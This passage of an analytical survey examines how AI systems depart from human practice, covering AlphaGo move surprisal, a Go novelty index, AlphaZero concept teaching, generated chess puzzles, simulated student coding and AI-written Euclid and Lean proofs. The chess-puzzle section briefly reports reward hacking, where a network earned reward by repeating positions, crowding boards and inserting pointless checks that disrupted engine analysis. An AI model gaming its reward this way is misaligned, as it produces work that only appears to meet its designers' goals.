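Google gave the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. So a surprisal of 9.2 nats doesn't show that a machine chose the move. Such moves may not be very rare as a group. If every position had 200 legal moves with a 1 in 10,000 chance each, a person would play one of them 2% of the time, or about twice in a game of 100 moves each. The relevant measure, as in chess, is how often AlphaGo played such moves compared with professionals.

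### A program that learned without human games

In October 2017, Silver and colleagues presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design to predict moves in what they describe as amateur games from the Go server KGS. They tested the networks on professional games. The table shows how often each network's top choice matched the professional's move, and the mean squared error of its predictions of who would win. Always giving both players an even chance would give an error of 0.25.

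| Network | Training time | Professional moves matched | Error on the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 20 blocks | 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 20 blocks | 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, 40 blocks | 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

(A block is a group of layers. One sentence in the paper has the human-trained network predicting winners better, but the results in the table show the reverse.)

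The self-taught network played better than the human-trained one, even though it was worse at predicting human moves. With search added to both, it overtook the human-trained player within 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues infer from this that AlphaGo Zero's strategy may be qualitatively different from human play.

These accuracies are fairly weak evidence for that. The gap between the two 20-block networks is 5.3 percentage points, and the human-trained network lost 6.1 points when the test changed from amateur games (60.4%) to professional ones. Changing the reference players therefore affected accuracy about as much as removing human games from training. The larger self-taught network also matched professionals more often than the smaller one, although there was no human-trained network of that size to compare it with. The test also used the networks without search. The larger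 network had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, so the accuracies describe a much weaker player than the one that won 100 games to 0 against the version Lee had faced.

The paper's analysis of corner sequences is more informative, because a Go player can look at a sequence and see how the program departed from human practice. Go players study joseki, standard exchanges of moves in a corner. Silver and colleagues counted how often particular ones appeared in AlphaGo Zero's games as training went on, treating rotated and reflected versions as the same. The program rediscovered several joseki that professionals commonly use, but it eventually preferred variations that people had not known. Human beginners learn early about ladders, chases that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

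### Finding the first new move in a game

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar comparison to people. The study used more than 5.8 million decisions by professional players from 1950 to 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game.

The novelty index compares a game with earlier games in the dataset, so it needs no model of human choice. The novel move is the first one at which the game's sequence of moves so far matches no earlier game. If the first nine moves have occurred before but the first ten have not, move 10 is the novel move. The index is 60 minus that move's number, so it would be 50 here, and 40 if the novel move were move 20.

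The superhuman program KataGo provides a separate measure of decision quality. KataGo picks its own best move in each position and estimates the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. The quality index is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo estimates a 55% chance of winning after its own move and 52% after the player's, the player's move scores 97. This separate measure helps with the skill confound, because a new move can be better or worse than the usual one.

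Quality changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose clearly after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Novelty had been drifting down, as one would expect when each new game has more earlier games to match. It then jumped, which means professionals began to leave known sequences earlier in the game.

Shin and colleagues also estimated how the quality of novel moves changed compared with other moves, holding the player and the move number fixed. The table shows their results relative to the quality of other moves before the programs appeared.

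| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The novel move in each game | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

Novel moves improved almost twice as much as the others, but on average they were still slightly worse (by 0.09 points). Each game has only one novel move. If that is one move in 60, novel moves directly account for only about 3% of the overall improvement. Leaving known sequences early might still have helped indirectly by leading to positions that players handled better. The other moves are also a mixed group, because they include every move after the novel one, when the whole sequence is new as well.

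### Whether players were copying the programs

Professionals might have improved simply by memorising the programs' moves. To test this, Shin and colleagues removed every decision that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The quality of the remaining 60% still rose after 2016. Novelty also rose when they counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice.

The quality of players' moves also improved between moves 21 and 50, where positions are too varied to memorise, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from a program's games to the record, dated just before the programs appeared, so that copying one of those sequences would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

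This is good evidence against the idea that players only memorise KataGo's top choices, but they can learn from programs in other ways. Someone who plays KataGo's second choice, or a move learned from another program, counts as differing from KataGo even if the two moves are almost equally good. The added games are also a small sample (600,000 moves would be 10,000 games at 60 moves each), and players who study with programs can see many lines that it does not include.

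Shin and colleagues say they have not established that the programs led players to try new moves, or that the new moves improved their play. They also leave open how else the programs might have improved play, and how novel moves before and after 2016 differ in kind. The timing is striking after 66 nearly flat years, but the programs became available to the whole profession at about the same time, so there is no obvious group of professionals without them for comparison.

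### When almost every position is new

The same index could measure a program's departure from human practice. A researcher would compare the program's games with all recorded human games up to a certain date, find the move at which each game first differs from all of them, and do the same for new games between people. This method doesn't need a network to estimate what people would do, so errors in a model's estimates for rare actions can't distort the result.

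Nearly every game soon becomes new, which limits this measure. In Shin and colleagues' data, more than half of the novel moves come before move 10, and 99% of games have left the record by move 21. After that, any move, ordinary or extraordinary, extends a new sequence. Move 37 would almost certainly not have counted as the novel move of its game, because the game would have left the record long before.

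How soon a game counts as new depends on which situations are treated as the same. If each player has placed two stones, they could have done so in four different orders, and the board can be rotated or reflected into eight orientations. A record that distinguishes all of these could contain the same opening in 32 forms. Merging them makes matches more common, so games count as new later.

A coarser description can also hide a departure from human play. Silver and colleagues compared sequences in single corners, which recur far more often than whole-board positions. For a time, AlphaGo Zero favoured the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner that the opponent has claimed. Professionals already played this sequence often, so comparing corners would not identify it as new. Yet Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) lists it among AlphaGo's unorthodox opening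 moves. It was unorthodox because of when the program played it, which a description of one corner leaves out.

A researcher could compute novelty at several levels of detail. A move that is new for the whole board but common for its corner is probably routine, while one that is new even as a local pattern deserves a closer look. A human-policy model sets the level of detail implicitly, because its training determines which positions it treats as similar. This allowed AlphaGo's network to assign a probability to move 37 in a position no one had seen before. However, the network's way of comparing positions is harder to inspect and dispute than a written matching rule.

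The novelty index also doesn't measure how unusual a departure is. A game that leaves the record through a trivial change in move order gets the same index as one that leaves it at the same point with a move that professionals find incomprehensible. The index therefore works best for finding candidates that a person or a human-policy model can then examine.

### References with a date

By October 2017, according to Nextgov, professionals were copying some of AlphaGo's unfamiliar openings in tournaments, including the 3-3 invasion. Experts might have thought these openings ill-conceived two years earlier. The professionals' results were not yet clearly better, perhaps because people didn't know how to follow up the moves. In April of that year, Google DeepMind (2017) described another of AlphaGo's lines as one most players would not consider. Kim Jiseok, a leading Korean professional, had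 already used it to win a tournament game.

The same move can be a departure from human practice in 2016 and normal play a few years later. A measure that pools games from all periods doesn't distinguish these cases. If the pool includes games by people who learned from AlphaGo, the measure will also make AlphaGo's play look closer to human practice than it was at the time.

One way to set a date is to use a network that takes the year as an input. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes one that was released in July 2024 and trained to imitate humans, using games by people of all ranks and from many periods. A user can set it to imitate an amateur of a given rank or professionals in a given year as far back as 1800 (*KataGo v1.15.x*). Carlson built the Go version of Matilda from this network and reports how well it predicted the moves of four groups of players before any correction.

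| Players | Period | Moves matched | Mean surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs, 5–6 dan | 2005–2015 | 52.3% | 1.651 |
| Amateurs, 7 dan and above | 2005–2015 | 53.5% | 1.586 |
| Professionals | 2014–15 | 52.1% | 1.583 |
| Professionals | 2025 | 55.5% | 1.447 |

(Dan grades rank strong players, and higher numbers are better.)

Professional moves from 2025 were easier to predict, even though the network's latest year setting is 2023. This may be because professionals who study with the same programs have come to play more alike, or because the network models recent games better. If a program had a mean surprisal of 1.55 at both settings, it would look slightly more predictable than professionals of 2014–15 but less predictable than those of 2025, so a baseline has to come from the same period as the reference.

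Changing the year while keeping the position and the move fixed would show how far practice has shifted. Suppose the network gives an early 3-3 invasion a probability of 1 in 500 when set to 2015 and 1 in 5 when set to 2020. The move's surprisal then falls from 6.2 nats to 1.6. For a program that played the move in 2016, the 6.2 nats measure its departure from practice at the time, and the drop of 4.6 nats measures how far people have since moved toward the program. Shin and colleagues' data would allow a check without this network, because they already contain KataGo's choice for every professional move. If professionals have moved toward the programs, the share of their moves that match KataGo's should rise after 2016.

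The year setting may not separate the periods completely, because one network learns from all of them. Recent games could affect its predictions for 2015 and make later fashions look too plausible. A network trained only on games from before the chosen date would avoid this, but it would have less data. The human games used to train AlphaGo's policy network were all played before the match, so they meet this requirement for move 37.

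Like Maia-3, the KataGo network doesn't look ahead, so it may overestimate the surprisal of moves that the strongest players find by calculation, whichever year the user chooses. KataGo's release notes, *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, compare its predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading", where reading means working out future moves.

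## Grandmasters and other judges: expert assessments of style

The novelty index can find moves that deserve a closer look, and experts are the obvious people to examine them. But experts make mistakes too, as when some observers took AlphaGo's move 37 for a malfunction. An expert's judgment also depends on the question, the choice of examples and what the expert knows about where the examples came from. In three recent studies, judges assessed whether a machine's work was new, beautiful or human.

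### Looking for concepts that human games lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They started from positions in AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and rejected ones. They looked for a direction in the network's internal activity along which positions on the preferred line score higher than those on the rejected lines (or lower, if the plan is to prevent something). They call such a direction a concept.

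Many of these candidates applied to only one position or repeated known ideas. The first filter kept concepts that a weaker player could learn. For each concept, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating it. They trained this earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

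The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and recorded its internal activity. In one of the later layers, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent directions of activity and the grandmasters' games 7,857, about 5% fewer. They took this as a sign that AlphaZero's games may contain ideas missing from human ones, and scored each concept v as

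novelty(v) = error(v, human games) − error(v, AlphaZero's games)

The error is the squared distance between v and its best approximation using a fixed number of the main directions in those games. If v has length 1, and the human directions capture 60% of its squared length while AlphaZero's capture 70%, the errors are 0.40 and 0.30, and the novelty is their difference, 0.10. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the earlier filtering.

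Like an occupancy measure, the filter compares the situations that people and the program reach, but it describes them in the network's terms. It may be too lenient, because the concepts come from AlphaZero's games, and directions from those games should fit them slightly better even when grandmasters know the ideas well. Extracting concepts from grandmasters' games in the same way and counting how many pass the filter would show how large this advantage is. There is also reason to expect a lot of overlap between human and AlphaZero concepts, since McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's internal representations, although it was trained without human games.

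### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and gave each three or four concepts. For each concept, the grandmaster solved four puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concept. The researchers didn't label the concepts, and they counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

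| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. The first figure is the rate at which some of the world's best players matched AlphaZero's move in positions chosen to bring out its less familiar ideas.

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. With only four puzzles at a time, a player with a constant 25% chance of solving each puzzle would appear to improve on about a third of concepts and get worse on another third by luck alone. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept is one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses averaging 0.85 must have a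 standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, so there was probably some real improvement, but the evidence is much weaker than the published error implies.

It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have started looking for stranger moves, though they think this is less likely with such experienced players. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared training on a concept with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. If grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles improved just as much, the specific concepts would not explain the gain.

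### Scoring a puzzle as counter-intuitive

Google DeepMind's work on chess puzzles emphasized beauty and surprise more than novelty. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) trained networks on about 4 million Lichess puzzles, then improved one of them with reinforcement learning. They rewarded that network for generating positions with a single clearly best move that was also counter-intuitive.

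To score counter-intuitiveness, the researchers compared shallow and deep searches by Stockfish. The most important factor was the depth at which Stockfish's top move first matched the one from its longest search. A smaller term penalised captures. The researchers set the weights using 39 hand-picked counter-intuitive positions and 45 others, then tested how well the score ranked 21 further counter-intuitive positions above 20 others. Its average precision was 0.74, where a perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.55. This result is slightly inflated because they chose this version of the score for doing best on those same test positions.

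The score correlates with a Lichess puzzle's difficulty rating (0.34) but barely with its popularity (0.02). Shallow Stockfish is also a doubtful model of human intuition, since weakened engines don't play like weaker people. Feng and colleagues suggest using engines such as Maia in future, which would be a more direct test.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of generated positions that passed both tests from 0.22% to 2.5%. The network also learned to earn reward without making good puzzles. Early versions repeatedly generated the same position or crowded the board with extra pieces. Some positions interfered with the engine's analysis by letting the defender give a series of pointless checks. The researchers added a KL penalty to keep the network close to its Lichess-trained starting point and withheld the reward from boards with too many pieces of one kind.

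Eight strong players then rated 40 puzzles in random order, ten from each of four sources, on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Source | Realism | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.74 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Lichess | 2.53 | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |
| Generated, selected by computer | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Generated, selected by people | 2.59 | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |

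Only the generated puzzles that people had picked scored above the book puzzles for creativity and fun. Every Lichess puzzle comes from a real game, yet the players rated the Lichess puzzles slightly less realistic than the hand-picked generated ones. The difference is small compared with the spread of the ratings, but it suggests that the players took "realistic" to mean something closer to "looks like good play" than to "could happen in a game".

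### Which puzzles the experts chose

In *Evaluating In Silico Creativity*, Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025) asked three well-known chess writers to review a booklet of the hand-picked puzzles, choose their favourites and explain the appeal. The reviewers were Amatzia Avni, an International Master for chess compositions, and the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler.

Avni, Levitt and Sadler all praised one puzzle, in which White gives check with a rook, leaving both rooks open to capture, so that a badly placed queen can retreat to the far corner and attack from there. Their other published selections, three by Avni, two by Levitt and three by Sadler, did not overlap. Veeriah and colleagues conclude that beauty in chess is highly subjective. They may be right, but a short list of favourites is a poor test of agreement, because two people who like the same twenty puzzles can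 easily name different ones. Sadler reported enjoying many puzzles that he didn't single out. Asking every expert to rate every puzzle would have separated differences in taste from differences in what they happened to mention.

The experts also criticized some positions as trivial or unrealistic, and found the collection less profound than traditional endgame studies. Levitt thought the compositions were not yet good enough to win prizes. Sadler prefers positions that could result from reasonable play by both sides, and loses interest when one side's pieces are plainly misplaced. He thought a rook and queen made a poor impression in one otherwise admired puzzle.

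Both stages of the generation process help explain this. The reward depends on what happens after the puzzle begins, so a position can score well even if no sensible game would lead to it. The KL penalty discourages such positions but doesn't rule them out. Some booklet puzzles came from a separate evolutionary search that added and removed pieces at random, and Feng and colleagues call the results unrealistic. Sadler objects to the position rather than the move, so surprisal misses the objection when it takes the position as given.

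### Real students or simulated ones

In *BEAGLE*, Wang, Cohn and colleagues (2026) asked judges directly whether a person had produced a record of behaviour. BEAGLE is a system that makes a language model write code like a beginner. Language models asked to imitate students tend to write correct code straight through, whereas real students alternate between writing and debugging. BEAGLE therefore uses a statistical model of student behaviour to decide when to plan, write or debug, and blocks the language model from using certain knowledge.

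Each of 71 judges watched 12 animated records of a program being written, six by students and six by BEAGLE, and labelled each one real or AI-generated. Of the 852 answers, 52.8% were correct. The judges recognised 62.2% of the real records but only 43.4% of the simulated ones, because they tended to call any record real. Signal detection theory separates this tendency from the ability to tell the two kinds apart. It converts each rate to a position z on the bell curve and subtracts:

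d′ = z(real records called real) − z(simulated records called real)

Here, d′ is z(0.622) − z(0.566) = 0.311 − 0.166, or about 0.15. A judge who could not tell them apart would have a d′ of 0, however often they answered "real".

A study can fail to find above-chance performance just because it is too small. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. They set the limits at a d′ of ±0.3, and the result fell significantly within them (p = 0.038). An unbiased judge with a d′ of 0.3 would be right 56% of the time, so the test does not rule out a small real ability. Judging from the published figures, the result would not have been significant with limits of ±0.2.

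The standard comparison with chance, which treats all 852 answers as independent, gave p = 0.053. But each judge gave 12 answers, and the real records came from a pilot study with only 13 sessions, so many judges must have seen the same records. A few unusually convincing or unconvincing records could therefore have changed the result. The finding can fairly be described as "hard to tell apart", but Wang and colleagues' word, "indistinguishable", is too strong.

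The judges included beginners, hobbyists, undergraduates, graduate students, professionals and educators. Graduate students and professionals did no better than beginners, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the records limit how well anyone can do. However, if the six groups were equal in size, each had about 12 judges. The difference in accuracy between two groups of that size would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a modest benefit from expertise could have gone unnoticed.

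The display also removed one clue, which is that BEAGLE writes whole functions at a time. The researchers split its changes into smaller steps resembling those recorded from people typing. This is sensible if the question is how students solve problems and not how they type, but the result applies only to the edited records.

The test also can't detect departures that appear only in aggregate, because each judge saw only six simulated records. In Wang and colleagues' main simulations, BEAGLE's mix of writing, debugging and assessing had a KL divergence of 0.31 from real students' mix, compared with 3.82 for a plainly prompted language model.

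### New, beautiful and human are different things

Experts can judge a move beautiful without finding it humanlike, as with the puzzle that all three chess experts admired. Sadler found its long retreats beautiful but also very engine-like and hard for people to spot. Another of Sadler's favourites was a variation on the smothered mate, a pattern chess players have known for centuries, so its appeal didn't depend on a new idea. Most judges thought BEAGLE's records looked human, although no person had produced them.

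None of the three questions quite measures departure from human practice. Novelty comes closest, but an expert who calls a move new may mean that nobody has played it, that few people would, or only that the expert hadn't seen it before. It might be better to ask experts how many out of 100 players at a stated rating would choose the move. Researchers could then compare the answer with Maia's probability for the move. They could also check the accuracy of the experts' estimates on common opening positions, where game records show how often people choose each move.

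### The purpose of a plan

Experts can also explain the purpose of an unusual move. One of the AlphaZero puzzles begins with a quiet queen move to d2. The grandmaster called it useful because it stops a knight from reaching e4, protects a pawn and prepares a later pawn advance on the b-file. The grandmaster found that later advance, which opens lines near White's own king, "not natural". The surprisal of the first move would have pointed to the wrong part of the plan, and the total surprisal of the whole line would have shown that it was rare but not why.

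In another puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3. AlphaZero also puts the bishop there, but first plays it to g5 and retreats only after Black attacks it with a pawn. The purpose of this apparent waste of time is to lure the pawn forward, which weakens Black's king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later. Schut and colleagues note that White is better with the pawn on its new square but would be lost if the pawn had not moved. Researchers can therefore test this kind of explanation by changing the position, which helps guard against experts inventing a purpose after the fact.

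Feng and colleagues had difficulty automating such judgments when they wrote programs to detect themes from chess books. One theme is the attacking withdrawal, in which a piece retreats to strengthen an attack. Their program first flagged a rook retreat that only prevented checkmate, then a bishop retreat that only saved the bishop. After they corrected for both, it flagged a knight retreat that fitted every rule but had little to do with why the puzzle worked. They could not find a way to measure whether a theme was central to a position.

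### Blinding, hindsight and cost

Avni and Levitt both refer to the booklet's puzzles as AI-generated, and the grandmasters knew that their solutions came from AlphaZero. Expecting a machine's moves to be strange may make an expert more likely to judge them so. The experts who reviewed Diplodocus's games, by contrast, did not know which agent was playing. For chess, a researcher could mix AlphaZero's moves with equally strong and rare moves by grandmasters and hide the source. If experts called both kinds "not natural" equally often, the phrase would describe rare good moves in general rather than anything peculiar to AlphaZero.

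Hindsight is easier to control. Schut and colleagues had the grandmasters commit to their own move before seeing AlphaZero's, so the first set of scores can't reflect knowledge of the answer. Comments made after seeing the solution are less reliable, because a plan that nobody would have found can seem obvious once explained.

The booklet's puzzles were selected from about 4 million generated positions. A computer ranked the positions and sorted them by theme, experienced players reviewed the top 50 for each theme, and the experts then chose their favourites from what remained. Their comments therefore show that the system can produce an admirable puzzle, but not how often it does. The judges were also not fully independent of the selection process. Books by Avni and Levitt had supplied some of the examples used to tune the counter-intuitiveness score and several of the themes used to sort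 the puzzles, so the process already favoured their ideas of a good puzzle.

Agreement between judges can depend on the scale they use. Wang and colleagues also had a language model rate BEAGLE's records for realism, and compared its ratings with those of two human raters. On a five-point scale, the raters couldn't reliably distinguish the middle levels. On a three-point scale, the language model's agreement with the scores the raters settled on after discussion was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A coarser scale makes agreement easier but hides small departures. Settling disagreements by discussion also removes the differences between judges that a human-to-human baseline would need to include.

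Expert time is the tightest limit. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, which was enough for only three or four concepts. A blind test with an 80% chance of detecting judges who are right 55% of the time needs about 780 independent answers. At 36 to 48 puzzles each, that would take 16 to 22 world-class players.

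## Mathematical proofs: comparing what human and AI proofs rely on

Expert judges are scarce, but a mathematical proof partly shows how it works by citing the earlier results it depends on. A program can compare these citations for two proofs of the same statement. Comparing human and AI proofs has become more pressing in 2026, as AI systems have settled many famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. A computer can confirm that such a proof is correct without showing whether it resembles one a mathematician would write.

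### Reproving Euclid

Euclid's *Elements* derives 465 propositions from 5 postulates, 5 common notions (such as "things equal to the same thing are equal to each other") and 132 definitions. Each proof may use only what comes before it. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had language models prove every proposition again. Claude Opus 4.6 did so three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, a fresh copy of the model received the statement and a list of everything it could cite. It wrote a proof and listed every item the proof used. It did not receive the human proof, although the models had almost certainly been trained on Euclid. The human proofs used for comparison came from Thomas Heath's English edition, which records the citations for each proof.

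To compare two proofs, Li and colleagues divide the number of items that both cite by the number that at least one of them cites. This is the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of citations, A and B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity between two proofs' sets of cited results is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. Suppose a human proof cites four earlier results, and an AI proof cites three of these and five others. They share three of nine distinct results, so the similarity is 3/9, or 0.33. If the AI proof cited all four of the human proof's results and four others, the similarity would still be only 4/8, or 0.50.

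The average similarity was about 0.68 between two Opus runs and 0.37 between an Opus proof and the human one. A separate AI judge then compared the arguments, classing a proof as taking a different route if its key intermediate conclusions differed from those in Heath's text. The table leaves out no errors, because all 26 confirmed errors in the Opus runs were repaired in a second attempt and the judge found none in the other two. "Foundations" are definitions, postulates and common notions, and the citation figures are approximate averages per proof.

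| Source | Propositions cited | Foundations cited | Same citations as Heath | Same route, different detail | Different route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heath's text | 3.5 | 0.5 | – | – | – |
| Opus 4.6 (average run) | 4.6 | 3.1 | 21 | 317 | 126 |
| Fable 5.1 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 28 | 403 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.5 | 5.0 | 9 | 295 | 161 |

Foundations make up about 40% of the citations in the Opus and Fable proofs and 48% in Astra's, compared with 13% in the human text. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up", a tendency to construct arguments from foundations instead of citing later, more established results.

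The table supports only part of that description. The AI proofs cite more earlier propositions than Heath's text does, not fewer. Propositions make up a smaller share of their citations because citations to foundations increased much more. The propositions they cite tend to come from earlier in the *Elements*, which is better evidence for the description.

### Strategy and bookkeeping

Much of the gap comes from differences in how completely the human and AI proofs list what they use. An Opus proof has about 3.6 more citations than the human one, and about 70% of the extra citations are to foundations. Heath's record never cites about 80 of the 142 foundations. When an AI proof cites the definition of a circle and the human proof relies on it without citing it, the similarity falls even though the reasoning is the same.

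The two sets also differ in size, which limits how similar they can be. The average human proof has 4.1 citations and the average Opus proof has 7.7. If the Opus set contained the whole human set, the similarity would be only about 0.53. Two sets of these sizes with a similarity of 0.37 would share about three of the human proof's four citations. This rough calculation from averages suggests that an Opus proof typically cites most of what the human proof cites, and a good deal more.

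The number of extra citations is a poor guide to whether a proof's strategy differs. Fable and Astra each make more than 4,900 citations, about 2.6 times as many as Heath's text, yet the judge found a different route in 34 of Fable's proofs and 161 of Astra's. By the judge's classification, strategy differs in 7% of propositions for Fable, 27% for Opus and 35% for Astra, and the other differences are bookkeeping. The models all seem to cite foundations habitually, but they differ in how often they find new routes.

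Those percentages depend on the judge's accuracy. Two of the study's authors reviewed 18 of the Opus proofs classed as different routes and agreed with all 18, though they found four borderline. With a sample this small, as many as 15% of such classifications could be wrong. They didn't review a sample of the proofs classed as the same route, so the judge may have missed some differences. The counts for Fable and Astra come from the judge alone.

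Opus tended to depart from the human proof on the same propositions in each run. It took a different route in all three runs for 67 propositions, compared with about nine expected if each run's different routes had fallen on propositions at random. Different routes are also more common where the human proof is long, rising from 10% of propositions with the shortest proofs to 69% of those with the longest. This doesn't show that the models' thinking becomes stranger as problems get harder, because a longer argument has more places to diverge.

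An AI proof that takes a different route from the human proof may still cite results that the human proof depends on indirectly. For example, the human proof might cite Pythagoras' theorem, while the AI proof cites the results that Euclid used to prove it. These results are upstream of the human proof. Among the Opus proofs with a different route, an average of 47% of the citations found only in the AI proof are upstream. Li and colleagues infer that human and AI proofs often use the same logical structure but enter it at different levels.

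That is plausible, but 47% is hard to interpret alone. A late proposition may depend indirectly on a large part of the *Elements*, so many citations chosen at random would also lie upstream. A fair comparison would draw random citations of the same types from the same books. The method also undercounts upstream citations, because a definition that Heath never cites can't count as upstream even when the human proof needs it.

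Li and colleagues also tried to change Astra's style by prompting. Telling it to prefer mature, previously proved propositions had almost no effect on its similarity to the human text (a Cohen's d of 0.047). Making the statements of earlier theorems easier to look up had a small effect (about 0.2), but foundations still made up 42–48% of citations. Li and colleagues conclude that the tendency is intrinsic to the model. Listing everything Heath's proofs use, under the same rule the models followed, would test the bookkeeping explanation more directly. If the similarity then rose sharply, most of the original gap would have come from what Heath chose to record.

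### Two proofs with no citation in common

The human and AI proofs of Proposition 5.18, for example, clearly use different strategies. In modern notation, the proposition states that if a:b = c:d, then (a + b):b = (c + d):d. The two proofs have a similarity of zero.

The human proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that (a + b):b equals (c + d):x for some x other than d. If x is smaller than d, Proposition 5.17, the converse of 5.18, gives a:b = (c + d − x):x. Since a:b is also c:d, Proposition 5.11 gives (c + d − x):x = c:d. But c + d − x is larger than c, so by Proposition 5.14 x must be larger than d, which is a contradiction. The case where x is larger than d works the same way.

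The AI proof works directly from Definition 5.5, the definition of equal ratios. It says that a:b = c:d if, for all whole numbers m and n, ma is greater than, equal to or less than nb exactly when mc is greater than, equal to or less than nd. One can check the conclusion by comparing m(a + b) with nb. If n is no larger than m, then m(a + b) is always greater than nb, and m(c + d) is always greater than nd. If n is larger, subtracting mb from both sides leaves ma and (n − m)b. By assumption, these compare in the same way as mc and (n − m)d, and adding md to both of the latter gives the result.

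The direct argument does more than spell out the steps of the human proof. It needs no contradiction, and it avoids assuming that a suitable x exists, which Euclid has not proved. But a modern mathematician would find the argument ordinary, so it departs from Euclid's proof, not from human practice in general.

### How differently two people would prove it

Heath's edition gives only one human proof of each proposition, so it can't show how similar two people's proofs would be. Proofs by two geometers working separately might also have a similarity of 0.37. The 0.68 can't serve as this baseline because it compares runs of one model, which is more like comparing repeated proofs by the same geometer. Li and colleagues report that proofs by different models are also generally more similar to each other than to Heath's, and they suggest adding proofs by other mathematicians.

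People may vary more than models do in how they approach problems. In an interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that the few models able to solve mathematical problems well differ only slightly in their approaches, much less than people do. He pointed out that the models tend to solve the same benchmark problems, but this is indirect evidence about their methods, since two solvers can succeed on the same problem in different ways.

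Pairs of known human proofs help put the similarity scores in context. In *Beyond Correctness*, Porto (2026) computed the same similarity for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Two proofs that the square root of 2 is irrational, which Porto had judged genuinely different, shared 5 of 18 premises, a similarity of 0.28. Two proofs of the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers shared none. Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes use different ideas, but in Lean both became a call to the same library theorem. Porto concludes that the measure compares formalisations, not the ideas behind them.

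Before computing the similarity, Porto removes basic premises that nearly every proof uses. The same filter would remove many of the routine citations from the Euclid comparison, but it would also remove Definition 5.5, which the AI proof of 5.18 depends on. A weight that grows with each citation's surprisal might work better, because a citation found in half of all proofs would count much less than a rare one.

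### Repetition in formal proofs

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares 96 AI-written proof projects with two kinds of human work. The AI projects were chosen at random from a large collection that OpenAI released in October 2026. The human work was mathlib, Lean's main library, which hundreds of people have written and reviewed, and two research projects that people wrote to prove particular results.

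The second reference matters because much human work doesn't follow mathlib's conventions. Aryal trained a small language model on mathlib's text and measured its average surprisal on other texts. This was 5.15 bits per token for held-out parts of mathlib, 6.67 for the human research projects and 7.00 for OpenAI's proofs. About three quarters of the gap between OpenAI's proofs and mathlib came from the names of lemmas and other objects. High surprisal under this model therefore mostly means that a text doesn't follow mathlib's conventions.

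Aryal then examined the complete proofs that Lean builds from the text, recording only the kind of step at each point. OpenAI's mixture of steps was 280 bits from mathlib's, 5.8 times the distance of about 49 bits between random samples of mathlib of the same size and the rest of mathlib. Some of this difference came from automated tactics, which are commands that fill in routine reasoning. When Aryal reduced their output to single steps or removed it, the ratio was still 3.4 to 3.9. For the human research projects, reducing the output to single steps lowered the ratio from 1.8 to 1.1, so automated tactics accounted for most of their difference from mathlib. The comparison doesn't control for subject matter, so part of OpenAI's remaining difference may come from proving theorems in other fields.

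The study's other main measure needs no outside reference. An intermediate claim can shorten a proof if the author proves it once and uses it several times. Aryal removes every intermediate claim by copying its proof to each place that uses it, then looks for repeated pieces. Let S be the size of this expanded proof, A its size with the author's own useful claims restored, and G its size when every repeated piece worth naming has a name. Then

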